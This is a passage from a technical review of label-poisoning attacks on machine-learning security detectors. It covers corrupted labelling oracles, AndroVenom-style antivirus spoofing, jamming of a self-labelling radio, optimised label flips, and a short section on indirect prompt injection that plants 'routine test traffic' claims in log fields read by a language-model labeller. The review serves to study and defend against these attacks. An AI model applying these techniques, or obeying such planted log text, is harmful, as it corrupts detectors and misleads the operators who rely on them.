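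Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017; a different Miller) argued in *Adversarial Learning* that the earlier attack appeared to work only because the oracle could mislabel the attacker's records. They conceded that the 2014 paper isn't very clear on this point, so the objection rests on their reading of it. They considered frequent mislabelling unrealistic and set out to test whether an attacker could succeed without it.

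The first test used the artificial data from the 2014 paper, two overlapping clouds of points with a known best dividing line. The oracle labelled every point correctly, according to its side of that line. The detector began with five labelled points from each class and requested one more label in each round. The attacker had access to all the information the detector used. In each round, the attacker considered many points exactly on the detector's current dividing line and added the one whose label seemed likely to help the detector least. The detector always requested a label for the point with the most uncertain classification, so it selected the attacker's point every time.

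Over ten trials, the attack increased the average error for about the first 15 labels but did no lasting damage. Once the detector had nearly found the best dividing line, correctly labelled points close to that line may even have helped it. Miller and colleagues remark in a footnote that mislabelling would likely have made the damage last.

The second test, on images of handwritten fives and sixes, delayed learning much more. Some of the attacker's images looked like a five and a six superimposed. The oracle, a model trained on the full dataset, had to label each image as one or the other. It's hard to say which label would be correct for such an image, so the labels were not falsified only in the sense that the oracle applied its usual rule. Miller and colleagues point out that a human oracle might refuse to label such an image, which would stop the attack.

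They also found a defence that needed fairly few resources. The detector selected some records for labelling by a different method, so that it didn't always select the attacker's. In the version that did best under attack, the detector made three-quarters of its selections by estimating which label would improve it most. They expected this defence to work even if the oracle mislabelled the attacker's records, but did not test that. It would presumably do little against a controller at the pumping station, who can label a selected window "normal" whenever it shows valve manipulation, without needing to influence which windows the detector selects.

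An attacker can therefore do some damage even when the oracle is honest, at least to a detector that is still learning. The claim that a mistaken oracle makes the damage permanent is plausible, but Miller and colleagues didn't directly compare the two kinds of oracle.

### When the same oracle labels the test data

A detector trained on false valve labels can get a perfect score if the test labels are false in the same way. An attacker who controls the labelling oracle can expect this to happen, because dataset builders usually label all their records before splitting them into training and test data. The false test labels also make an accurate detector score lower than one that has learned the false labels.

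Suppose the attacker has labelled every valve-manipulation window "normal" in both of the station's 10,000-window sets. The operators compare two detectors. One catches every attack, and is perhaps an older version from before the attacker took over the labelling. The other is new and misses all 50 valve attacks.

| | Scored against true labels | Scored against the controller's labels |
|---|---|---|
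| Detector that catches every attack | 100% accuracy, 100% precision, 100% recall | 99.5% accuracy, 90% precision, 100% recall |
| Detector that misses the valve attacks | 99.5% accuracy, 100% precision, 90% recall | 100% accuracy, 100% precision, 100% recall |

The good detector raises 500 alarms, 50 of them false according to the controller's labels, while the bad detector matches those labels perfectly. A quality check that compares each new version with the last would approve the bad detector as an improvement. Engineers who investigated the good detector's 50 "false" alarms would find that they all involved valves, and might well adjust the detector to ignore valve movements, which is what the attacker wants.

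The same problem affects some defences against poisoning. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, note that attackers may place poisoned examples in the training data, the test data or the *validation set*, which developers use to adjust a model before the final test. They describe a defence that looks for training examples that reduce the model's accuracy on a clean validation set. If the controller has labelled the validation set, correctly labelled valve attacks would lower the measured accuracy, so the defence would remove them and keep the falsely labelled ones. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis consider attacks harder to detect when the defender has no time stamps, records of origin or other means of finding a subset that is certainly clean.

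An editor who changes only the training file doesn't have this advantage, because the test labels are still correct. A co-labeller has part of it, because the windows on which the honest analysts were outvoted may appear in the training set or the test set.

### Why hashes, signatures and access controls pass a false label

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one label will almost certainly change it. The station can save the hash when it stores its labels, recalculate it before each training run, and stop if the two differ. This would catch someone who later edited the stored labels, but not an analyst who recorded a valve attack as "normal" before the station saved the hash.

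Digital signatures and access controls don't stop a dishonest analyst from entering false labels. A signature establishes who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, so the analyst's signature on a false label is still valid, although it may help investigators later. Access controls allow the entry because the analyst has permission to enter labels.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied a case where hashes work very well. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption or label for each image, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains that have since expired, so an attacker can buy such a domain and put a different image at the old address. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two very large datasets. The attacker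 doesn't change any labels. The new image x′ inherits the old image x's label, which gives the pair (x′, g(x)), so the attacker bypasses the oracle without corrupting it. An intruder could do the same at the pumping station by swapping the stored readings under an existing label.

A hash of each original image prevents this attack completely, because the user's software discards any image that doesn't match, but the software also discards images that somebody has only resized or cropped. For one dataset of 3.3 million images, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched the originals.

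Their defence assumes that the dataset's maintainers are honest and that nobody has poisoned the original list. They acknowledge that a compromised maintainer could distribute malicious labels, and suggest public records of what each dataset contains, partly so that outsiders can help find inaccurate labels. That might work for captioned photographs, but it would be much less useful for pressure readings, because outsiders rarely have the evidence to check them.

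Official guidance acknowledges the problem but gives it less attention than file protection. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends hashes, access controls and a permanent record of changes. It also recommends signing the original data and every revision. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency's announcement of the guidance, encourages critical infrastructure operators to review that guidance, and this would probably include operators of pumping stations.

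Some of NSA's guidance concerns whether data are true. The agency advises organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before using it, and to consider requiring the supplier to certify formally that it contains no data known to be compromised. It suggests fact-checking and cross-verification to counter deliberately planted inaccuracies. It also warns that *content credentials*, signed records of where a file came from and how it has been edited, can't establish on their own that the content is true. However, NSA's list of risks has no separate entry for the people and programs that supply labels, so an organisation could follow most of the advice without considering who checks them.

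The guidance suggests that slow changes in the data are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This advice could mislead defenders, because an attacker who controls the oracle and falsifies labels gradually would produce slow changes.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest protecting a dataset's integrity after cleaning it, which is sensible, but this also protects any false labels that the cleaning missed.

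These measures don't check whether records agree with the world outside the computer, a concern that comes from accounting. A ledger can be well guarded and add up correctly while listing goods that were never in the warehouse. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed integrity rules for business computing, now known as the Clark-Wilson model, to cover this *external consistency* as well as internal consistency. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, summarise the relevant rule as a requirement to verify that trusted data are "consistent representations of the real world".

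At the pumping station, a matching hash and a complete set of labels are evidence that the dataset is internally consistent. Testing its external consistency requires finding out what happened to the valve. A working group at the workshop proposed a "reality check" modelled on the confirmation slips that auditors send to the people affected by a transaction. For a suspicious "normal" label, a useful check needs a source other than the oracle that assigned it. An investigator might ask the maintenance crew whether they were working on the valve at the time, or look at the log of the workstation that sent the command.

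Clark and Wilson also required separation of duties, so that no one controls a whole process alone. The working group considered separation adequate if nobody acting alone can start a harmful action. A sole annotator fails that standard, and so does a team whose members each label different windows. Independent labelling applies the principle of separation, but the group regarded having two people enter the same data as its weakest form and preferred to add random assignments and staff rotation.

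The workshop's participants thought the model was a useful first approximation that needed much more work. Its reality rule can be hard to follow, because establishing why a valve closed months ago is much harder than counting crates in a warehouse.

### Is this a separate threat model?

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, what they want, and what the defender can still rely on. There is a good case for treating control of the labelling oracle as ordinary data poisoning with one more capability. Vassilev and colleagues already cover it as the case where the label limit does not apply. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics, it changes only which pairs the attacker may add. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis define poisoning broadly enough to include mislabelled examples in training, validation or test data, and mention insiders as possible culprits. If 50 valve windows are labelled "normal",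 the detector learns the same thing whether the attacker edited the labels or controlled the oracle that assigned them.

The sceptic's view seems right as a classification of attacks, but it is less useful as a guide to defence. Defences against poisoning usually depend on something the attacker hasn't corrupted, such as an older copy of the labels, a clean validation set, or a steady supply of correct new records. Wang and colleagues, for example, analyse two filters that learn what normal training data look like from an initial set that the attacker can't change. An attacker who controls the labelling oracle may have labelled all of these. The defender then has to plan for a stronger attack and for losing the standard they would use to judge the detector.

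How much this matters depends on whether the station has labels from another source. If a second team used the workstation's logs to label just 20 valve-manipulation windows, and the detector missed all 20, the operators would know something was wrong. The attacker would then be an ordinary poisoner with an extra capability, as the sceptic says. But if one analyst labels the training data, the test data and the sample for the annual audit, the operators need a threat model in which that analyst may be dishonest.

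## Making an honest labeller give false labels

An attacker who can't bribe an analyst or edit the label file may still be able to control what the analyst sees. At the pumping station, an intruder could manipulate a valve when a maintenance crew was due to work on it. The analyst would find the booking in the crew's schedule and label the window "normal". The label would be false even though the analyst was honest and every later copy of the file matched the first.

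In label spoofing, an attacker gets an honest labeller to give false labels. Much of the experimental evidence for this attack comes from malware detection, where the honest labeller is a group of antivirus products.

### Harmless apps that antivirus engines call malware

New files arrive too quickly for people to label malware collections by hand, so many dataset builders use the antivirus consensus from VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through about 70 antivirus engines and keeps a copy. *Maat* (2020), a study of how to turn the number of detections into a label, calls the usual thresholds subjective and warns that a threshold that works well today may stop working when VirusTotal changes its engines.

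Many engines rely partly on *signatures*, which are patterns taken from known malware. An engine that finds such a pattern may flag the file even if the rest of it is harmless. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) presents AndroVenom, an attack that exploits this behaviour. An IEEE journal published the final version of the paper in March 2026.

The attacker adds a tiny piece of known malware to a harmless Android app and uploads the app. The fragment does nothing when the app runs, but antivirus engines recognise it, VirusTotal reports the detections, and a dataset builder collects the app as an example of malware. The attack targets detectors that other people later train on the engines' verdicts, and leaves the engines themselves unaltered.

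The fragment sits in a part of the app that three widely used feature-extraction programs ignore. The engines examine the whole file, but the later detector receives only the features, which are the same as the original app's. The attacker has in effect flipped a label without touching the label store. This also gets around the limit that an honest oracle places on a submitter, which holds only if the oracle and the detector examine the same record.

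It's debatable whether the engines have made a mistake. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the engines correctly identify a piece of known malware in an app that is still harmless. Flagging such a file is sensible caution for an antivirus product. The label becomes false when a dataset builder takes it to mean that the app behaves maliciously.

To test the first half of the attack, Lan and colleagues prepared altered versions of 20,284 harmless apps and uploaded 160 of them, chosen at random, to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 engines then available. Adding a fragment involves taking an app apart and reassembling it, which might itself look suspicious, so the researchers also submitted all 20,284 apps reassembled without a fragment. No engine flagged any of these, which leaves little doubt that the fragments caused the detections. The engines' verdicts also pointed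 to the malware family that the fragment came from, so an attacker can choose the family.

Whether 13 detections produce a false label depends on the builder's threshold. A builder who required five would label nearly all of these apps malware, while one who required 20 would reject most of them. The paper's introduction gives the average as 20 engines. The 160 uploads don't support that figure, although 22 engines flagged the altered app in each of two case studies.

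Lan and colleagues kept the number of uploads small to avoid polluting a public dataset, and VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at their request. For a larger test, they installed 19,067 altered apps on simulated phones with nine commercial antivirus products and no internet connection. Each app triggered an alert from at least one product. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2%, which can't be right, since one product in nine is 11%. The paper may mean an average of two products. In that case, a builder who required a majority of the nine would have labelled few of the apps as malware. Lan and colleagues suggest that phone antivirus products store fewer signatures and often depend on a connection to the vendor.

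### From false labels to false alarms

Lan and colleagues simulated the second half of the attack, again to avoid polluting public data. They used about 40,000 apps, half harmless and half malicious, and trained detectors on 80% of them. They repeated the split ten times.

In the untargeted version, Lan and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malware. Each detector scores apps, and its operator sets the score that raises an alarm. They compared a setting that raises false alarms on 1% of harmless apps with a stricter one that does so on 0.1%. When 1% of the training set (328 apps) had false labels, the share of malware a neural network caught fell from 54.9% to 43.3% at the stricter setting, though results varied widely between runs. At the looser setting, it fell only from 90.3% to 88.3%. With false labels on 20% of the training set, the network caught 46.7% of malware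 at the looser setting, while a detector built from decision trees still caught 91.3%. To falsify that many labels, an attacker would need builders to accept more than 6,500 spoofed apps.

The targeted version of the attack needed far fewer samples. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the victim and added slightly different variants of it, labelled "malware", to the training data. Five variants, or 0.015% of the training data, were often enough to make the detector flag the genuine app.

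| Detector | Runs in which it flagged the genuine app, at 1% false alarms | The same, at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest using sequences of function calls | 100% | 90% |
| Random forest using a map of function calls | 100% | 80% |

At the looser setting, the five variants changed each detector's overall recall by less than one percentage point. A quality check on overall scores would therefore miss the attack, as it could at the pumping station.

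The stricter setting protected some detectors. Under it, the linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants, but it caught only about 57% of malware instead of 92%. The boosted trees did not flag TikTok with five variants, but they did in 30% of runs with ten and 80% with 100.

These figures come from variants that Lan and colleagues created by changing one of the numerical features that describe TikTok, without altering the app itself. It isn't obvious that a working app could have exactly the resulting features. Real engines gave false verdicts on real apps, and false labels misled detectors in the laboratory, but the experiments didn't test the step between these results, which is whether a dataset builder would collect the spoofed apps.

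AndroVenom also can't make malware look harmless, because a fragment of known malware can only make a harmless app look malicious. An attacker can use it to damage a competitor's reputation or, with enough false labels, to weaken a detector in general, but not to get a chosen piece of malware past the detector. Lan and colleagues call the attack on TikTok an integrity attack, which fits NIST's taxonomy.

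Lan and colleagues describe ways to limit the damage. Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so antivirus companies could exempt well-known apps that still carry the genuine signature. Detector builders could also extract features from the part of the app that current programs ignore.

They tested a defence that looks for training examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours, and used it against 100 variants of TikTok. At the looser setting it hardly helped. With 11 neighbours, four of the five detectors still flagged TikTok in every run, and the linear classifier flagged it in 90% of runs. At the stricter setting, the defence's effect varied widely between detectors.

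| Detector, at 0.1% false alarms | Flagged TikTok: no defence | Flagged TikTok: defence | Malware caught: no defence | Malware caught: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Boosted decision trees | 80% | 0% | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Neural network | 30% | 80% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Random forest, call sequences | 100% | 0% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| Random forest, call map | 100% | 0% | 62.6% | 12.7% |

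The defence stopped both random forests from flagging TikTok, but they then missed about nine in ten pieces of malware. It did similar harm to random forests trained on clean data, so an operator who used it as a precaution would detect far less malware even if there had been no attack.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the defence fails because the variants are so similar that each one's nearest neighbours are mostly other variants with the same false label. That explanation fits an attack with 100 variants better than one with five. If the defence checks 11 neighbours and there are only five variants, at most four of a variant's neighbours can be other variants, and correctly labelled apps could outvote them. The defence might therefore do better against the smaller attack, which Lan and colleagues didn't test.

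### Does it help to consult 70 engines?

Before AndroVenom, labelling with many antivirus engines seemed a good safeguard. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) wrote in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, that it was "almost impossible" for an attacker to control the labels of poisoned examples, because security companies normally label training samples with multiple independent engines. They therefore considered clean-label poisoning the more practical threat.

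The argument works if the engines make mistakes independently, as the honest analysts did in the three-analyst example, but antivirus engines often don't. Many companies have signatures for the same well-known malware, so a single fragment can set off a dozen engines.

The voting rule also makes one kind of false label easier to produce than the other. Suppose a builder labels a file malware if at least ten of 70 engines flag it. An attacker has to fool ten engines to get a harmless file labelled malware, but to get malware labelled harmless, the attacker has to stop all but nine of the engines that recognise it from flagging it. Adding engines while keeping the threshold at ten makes the first attack easier and the second harder.

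In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on Windows programs. They removed or added signs of malware by making small changes to the parts of a file that antivirus engines rely on. Unlike AndroVenom, their method doesn't need a part of the file that the later detector ignores.

Their results on VirusTotal show the same imbalance. The average number of detections rose from 0 to 25.9 for 30 harmless programs and fell from 52.4 to 29.4 for 30 pieces of malware. Yang and colleagues put the common threshold for labelling a file as malware at about ten detections, so the harmless programs would typically receive false labels and the malware would keep its true ones. The average piece of malware lost 23 detections but would have had to lose about 43 to be labelled harmless. They estimate that changes aimed at all 70 or so engines would still alter only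 a tiny part of each file, but VirusTotal's limits on queries prevented a full test. Ling and colleagues' view therefore still applies to some extent to attackers who want to hide malware, but much less to those who want to discredit harmless software.

Hiding malware was easier in the laboratory. Yang and colleagues ran 13 engines on their own computers and labelled a file malware if any engine flagged it, so hiding malware meant evading all 13. They falsified labels for 60 target programs, 30 malicious and 30 harmless, then trained eight kinds of detector on the results. The detectors misclassified the unaltered targets 92% of the time on average when the training data contained 100 altered copies of each target, and 56% of the time when it contained five. The 100 copies of one target amount to 0.06% of the training data, and the copies of all 60 targets together amount to about 3.7%.

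The detectors' average scores on other files hardly changed. Six existing defences reduced the success rate only to between 82% and 87%.

Yang and colleagues didn't require the altered malware to work, since its only purpose was to enter the training data. Malware too damaged to run arguably deserves the label "harmless", but that label still misleads the detector, because the damaged file has almost the same features as the working original, for which the label is wrong.

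This experiment has the same gap as AndroVenom, because Yang and colleagues put the altered files into the training data themselves. They recommend that builders record where each file came from, limit the influence of near-identical files, and look more closely at files the engines disagree on. The third recommendation would cover most of Lan and colleagues' 160 apps, which about four-fifths of the engines passed as clean.

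### When a physical event sets the label

In *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated a jamming attack on a self-labelling radio like the one described earlier. The radio shares a channel with another transmitter. In each time slot, it measures the signal on the channel, and a neural network uses the ten latest measurements to predict whether the channel is idle or busy. If the prediction is "idle", the radio transmits. The receiver replies with a short acknowledgement if the message gets through.

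The radio later retrains its network on its own experience. After transmitting in a slot, it labels the slot "idle" if an acknowledgement arrived and "busy" if none did. This rule is reasonable when there is no attacker, because transmissions on a busy channel usually fail.

The attacker first observes the channel and listens for acknowledgements, which it does not need to decode. It trains a second neural network on 1,000 observations to predict which transmissions will succeed, then jams those transmissions. No acknowledgement arrives, so the radio labels an idle slot "busy". The radio's measurements are genuine and it has applied its rule correctly, but the attacker has prevented the acknowledgement that the rule depends on.

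After the radio retrained on 1,000 further examples collected under this attack, its false alarm rate, the share of idle slots it judged busy, rose from 2.68% to 53.10%. The share of busy slots it missed rose from 1.03% to 31.96%, and its throughput fell from 96.4% of the ideal to 46.4%. Jamming its ordinary transmissions reduced throughput further, to 22.7%, but only while the jamming continued. An attacker who jams during retraining can stop afterwards and leave the radio with a bad model. This takes less energy than continuous jamming and is harder to notice.

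Idle slots labelled "busy" would explain the rise in false alarms. The rise in missed busy slots is harder to explain, because jamming can block an acknowledgement but can't create one, so it can't make the radio label a busy slot "idle". Contradictory labels on similar measurements may have left the network unable to separate the two classes. The retraining rule may also have reduced accuracy by itself, because it gives no label to slots in which the radio stayed silent, and these would include most of the busy ones. Sagduyu and colleagues don't report what happened when the radio retrained without an attacker, so their figures don't separate the effect of the false labels from that of retraining.

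In another simulation, the attacker jammed the measurements instead of the transmissions. After the radio retrained on those false features, its throughput fell to 46.43%, almost exactly the same as with false labels. But only 34% of its transmissions succeeded, compared with 85% after the attack on the labels. The radio trained on false labels transmitted too rarely, while the one trained on false measurements often transmitted at the wrong time.

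The damage also depends on the setup. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) again simulated jammed measurements in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, a later paper from the same year, this time taking labels from the other transmitter's true state. Throughput after retraining fell only from 98.96% to 87.27%. True labels may have protected the radio, but the two simulations differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that.

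The mechanism could apply to security sensors, although the radio isn't a security detector and the 2019 results are for one small simulated network. Suppose a script at the pumping station labelled a window "normal" whenever a valve confirmed that it had reached the ordered position. An intruder could get attack windows labelled "normal" by forging the confirmation, or get normal windows labelled as something else by blocking it.

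### When a language model does the labelling

Language models can be misled in another way, because they respond to text and security logs contain a lot of text written by outsiders. A web server's log, for example, records the address a visitor requested and the name the visitor's browser reported. An attacker could use one of these fields to tell a language model labelling the log that the entry is routine test traffic. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, because the attacker's instructions reach the model through material it was asked to process.

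Training a model to ignore instructions in its data would solve only part of the problem. An intruder at an operator's workstation in the pumping station could write "valve test, approved by shift supervisor" in the operating notes. This statement is false but contains no instruction to ignore. A model would have much the same grounds for accepting it as a human analyst, and would need evidence from another source to detect that it was false.

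The malware experiments don't indicate how often such attacks would succeed against a language model, because antivirus engines that match signatures respond to fixed patterns, while a language model's answer can depend on the wording of the log entry, the rest of the prompt and the model's training. Pressure and flow readings contain no text, so a model that saw only those would be less exposed to this kind of manipulation, but also less able to tell an attack from maintenance. An operator could measure the risk by adding misleading notes to records whose true labels are known and counting how many labels change.

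### Incidents outside the laboratory

Attackers have already tried to falsify the labels that working security systems learn from. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

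These spammers were co-labellers because they supplied false labels themselves, and the honest part of the process was the system that collected the reports. The incident is good evidence that attackers try this, but Bursztein doesn't say how much any of the attempts affected the filter, so it is weak evidence that the method works.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. He also advises comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and checking before release that it correctly classifies a carefully chosen set of examples. The limit makes an attack more expensive because spammers need more accounts, but Bursztein notes that accounts are for sale on black markets. The test set protects only the kinds of email it includes.

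People also use false reports against legitimate content. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google to harm a competitor, a purpose similar to the one Lan and colleagues imagined for AndroVenom.

In another incident, someone used a program to produce many mutated versions of a common kind of ransomware and uploaded them to VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits researchers at the security company McAfee with discovering the attack, after they noticed that all the samples had the same compile time. Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study*, an earlier account from a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, reports that several antivirus vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run.

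The same account concludes that the mutated files poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise this ransomware. It's hard to tell how serious this was, because neither account gives a detector's performance before and after the incident. It's also not certain that the labels were false, since the files came from ransomware, although "ransomware" is a poor description of a file that can't run. The incident could count as poisoning either way, because the technique, as defined in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, "may or may not require modifying the labels".

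Neither the Gmail attempts nor the VirusTotal uploads involved physical sensors. The radio experiments did model a physical sensor, but only in simulation.

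## Choosing which labels to falsify

An attacker who can falsify labels still has to decide which ones. Each false label may require building a spoofed file or deceiving an analyst, and each adds to the chance that somebody notices. Methods of choosing range from picking labels at random to calculating a set of flips that makes a detector respond to a secret signal.

### Two problems, one inside the other

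The attacker chooses labels, but cares about how the detector behaves after training on them. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote this as two nested optimisation problems. Slightly simplified, they are:

- Attacker: choose the flips z that make M(θ) as large as possible.
- Defender: θ is the set of weights with the lowest training loss on records xᵢ with labels yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ).
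- Budget: c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + cₙzₙ ≤ C.

The true label yᵢ is +1 for "attack" and −1 for "normal", and zᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips that label and 0 otherwise. Loss grows as predictions get worse. Flipping label i uses cᵢ of the attacker's total budget C. Xiao and colleagues set every cᵢ to 1, but an attacker could assign higher values to windows that someone is likely to check.

M is the attacker's measure of success. Xiao and colleagues used the total loss on correctly labelled test data, which rewards errors of any kind, so theirs is an availability attack. The attacker can turn it into an integrity attack by changing M, for example to:

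M = (average loss on valve-manipulation windows) − λ × (average loss on all other windows)

The number λ reflects how much the attacker wants to avoid being noticed. With error rates in place of loss, the two measures rank the two relabelling attacks on the pumping station in opposite order. Flipping 3,000 random labels caused errors on 30% of all windows, and flipping the 50 valve labels caused errors on 0.5%, so the random attack scores far higher on the first measure. On the second, with λ set to 1, the random attack scores 30 − 30 = 0 and the valve attack scores 100 − 0 = 100.

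Many attacks fall between targeted and availability attacks. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes them with a *filter function*, which marks each possible example as a target or not. An attack is targeted in the narrowest sense if the function marks a single example, and it is an availability attack if the function marks every example. The paper calls the extra errors on marked examples *target damage* and the extra errors on the rest *collateral damage*. *Fragile Giants* (2024) likewise places attacks on a group of examples between targeted and availability attacks.

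Solving the nested problem exactly is impractical for all but tiny datasets, because each flip changes the trained detector and therefore how much damage every other flip would do. Xiao and colleagues tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses a greedy shortcut. A program flips one label, retrains the classifier, measures the damage and restores the label. After testing every label, it keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the process on the remaining labels. Flipping 20 of 100 training labels this way raised a linear classifier's error rate 2.8-fold on breast-cancer data, 6-fold on handwritten digits and 4.5-fold on spam. Choosing those 20 flips requires training the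 classifier 1,810 times. Choosing 50 among the pumping station's 10,000 labels would require nearly 500,000 rounds of training, which is feasible only if the detector trains quickly.

### Three flips among 10,000 labels

An attacker can solve a small case by hand if the detector is a nearest-neighbour one, which has no weights to fit. It stores the training windows and gives each new window the majority label among the most similar stored ones.

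Suppose the station's detector classifies each window by a majority vote of five neighbours, and the attacker expects to produce a window whose neighbours are all labelled "attack". Flipping two labels would still leave a three-to-two vote for "attack", so the attacker must flip three, or 0.03% of the 10,000 labels, to reverse the decision. A greedy search that counted only changed decisions would not favour the first or second flip, because neither changes the result by itself.

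The attacker has ten possible sets of three labels to flip and would pick the one that affects the fewest other windows. They also need to predict their own readings well enough to know which stored windows will be the neighbours. That could be difficult at a pumping station, where pressure and flow vary with demand.

Hiding valve manipulation in general requires flipping more labels. If the five neighbours of any new valve-manipulation window are effectively a random five of the 50 stored ones, flipping 30 of those labels would hide about 69% of new windows, and flipping 40 would hide about 95%. Forty flips are only 0.4% of all the labels. Jagielski and colleagues prove that detectors that classify locally, as this one does, are inherently vulnerable to such attacks.

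### Random flips and one-way flips

Random flipping requires no knowledge of the detector. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels in each class for eight malware detectors, using data on about 216,000 Windows files. On unaltered test data, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour detector fell from 97.4% to 86.6% and then 82.2%. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, fell from 92.3% to 83.3% and then 77.6%.

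Some of their other results are hard to interpret. A small neural network improved from 71.9% to 83.3% when a tenth of its labels were false. A decision tree scored only 59.7% with clean labels, although answering "malware" every time would have scored about 65%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that several models fitted their training data too closely, so the changes in those models' scores are probably weak evidence of how false labels affect them.

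Random flips are inefficient partly because they push a detector toward both classes at once. *One-way flips*, which change labels only from one class to another, avoid this. Suppose a detector follows the majority label among similar windows, and an attacker wants it to classify attacks as normal. An attacker who flips labels at random would have to reverse more than half of them, or over 5,000 at the station. Flipping only "attack" to "normal" takes just over half of the 500 attack windows, or about 251 flips, and doesn't change the labels of normal windows.

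The attacker needs to know only what the labels mean. The Gmail spammers did something similar when they reported spam as "not spam". However, the 251 flips would cut the share of windows labelled "attack" from 5% to about 2.5%, so an operator might notice just by counting labels.

### Flips guided by the detector's loss

Much of the early work on choosing which individual labels to flip concerned *support vector machines*, or SVMs. An SVM separates two classes with the widest margin it can, while tolerating some examples on the wrong side with a penalty that grows with their distance. The boundary is a straight line or flat surface in the simplest version, and a function called a kernel allows it to curve. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, made a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand flipped labels. *Dataset Security for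 Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that the flips they chose did damage even when they trained the SVM to be robust.

Xiao and colleagues then developed a method called ALFA. It replaces the nested problem with the easier one of finding false labels that have a high loss under the original SVM but a low loss under an SVM trained on them. Such labels move the boundary far from where it should be.

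ALFA makes two copies of each training example, one with the true label and one with the false label. Each copy has a weight between 0 and 1, and the two weights add up to 1. The program trains an SVM on the weighted copies, then shifts weight towards the copies whose loss has fallen most compared with the original SVM, without exceeding the budget. It repeats these two steps until the weights settle, usually after five to ten rounds. The attacker then flips the labels whose false copies have the most weight. The calculation took about three seconds for 300 examples.

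Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with random flips and two simpler rules on ten datasets. One rule first flips the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, imitating a careless labeller who gets the hard cases wrong. The other starts with the furthest examples, imitating a malicious labeller who deliberately mislabels easy cases.

Two of the datasets, "acoustic" and "seismic", almost certainly contain sensor data. Xiao and colleagues downloaded them from the website of LIBSVM, a program for training SVMs. mldata's *SensIT Vehicle (acoustic)* (2010) lists a dataset from the same source, and *Vehicle sensIT* (Duarte and Hu, 2014) traces the combined data to work on classifying vehicles with distributed sensor networks. If so, the labels describe vehicles rather than attacks. The table gives the share of 200 training labels that each method had to flip before the SVM did no better than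 guessing.

| Dataset and boundary | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic, straight | 41.5% | 77.4% | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Acoustic, curved | 16.3% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% |
| Seismic, straight | 40.7% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 28.7% |
| Seismic, curved | 24.0% | 64.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

With curved boundaries and 200 training examples, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With straight boundaries, it beat every other method on only four, and flipping the furthest examples first often did about as well. But on some datasets that rule overshot and pushed the error rate past 50%, so a defender could do better than guessing by reversing every answer.

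Flipping the nearest examples first was the least effective method in all these tests. Honest mistakes on borderline cases may therefore do much less harm than the same number of deliberate flips, so a detector that copes well with ordinary labelling errors could still be vulnerable to an attacker.

The training sets were very small, which may make curved-boundary SVMs look more fragile than they would be in practice. On the acoustic data, ALFA needed to flip 2.9% of 100 labels, 7.1% of 200 and 7.8% of 300. With a straight boundary, it needed about 17% at all three sizes. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later tested further shortcuts on both kinds of SVM in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2014).

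### Flips within one group

All the flips in those SVM experiments were meant to raise the overall error rate. Jagielski and colleagues instead aimed to cause errors only on a *subpopulation*, a group of similar examples. Their attacker can't see the training data or edit its labels, but has separate data of the same kind and can add new examples with false labels.

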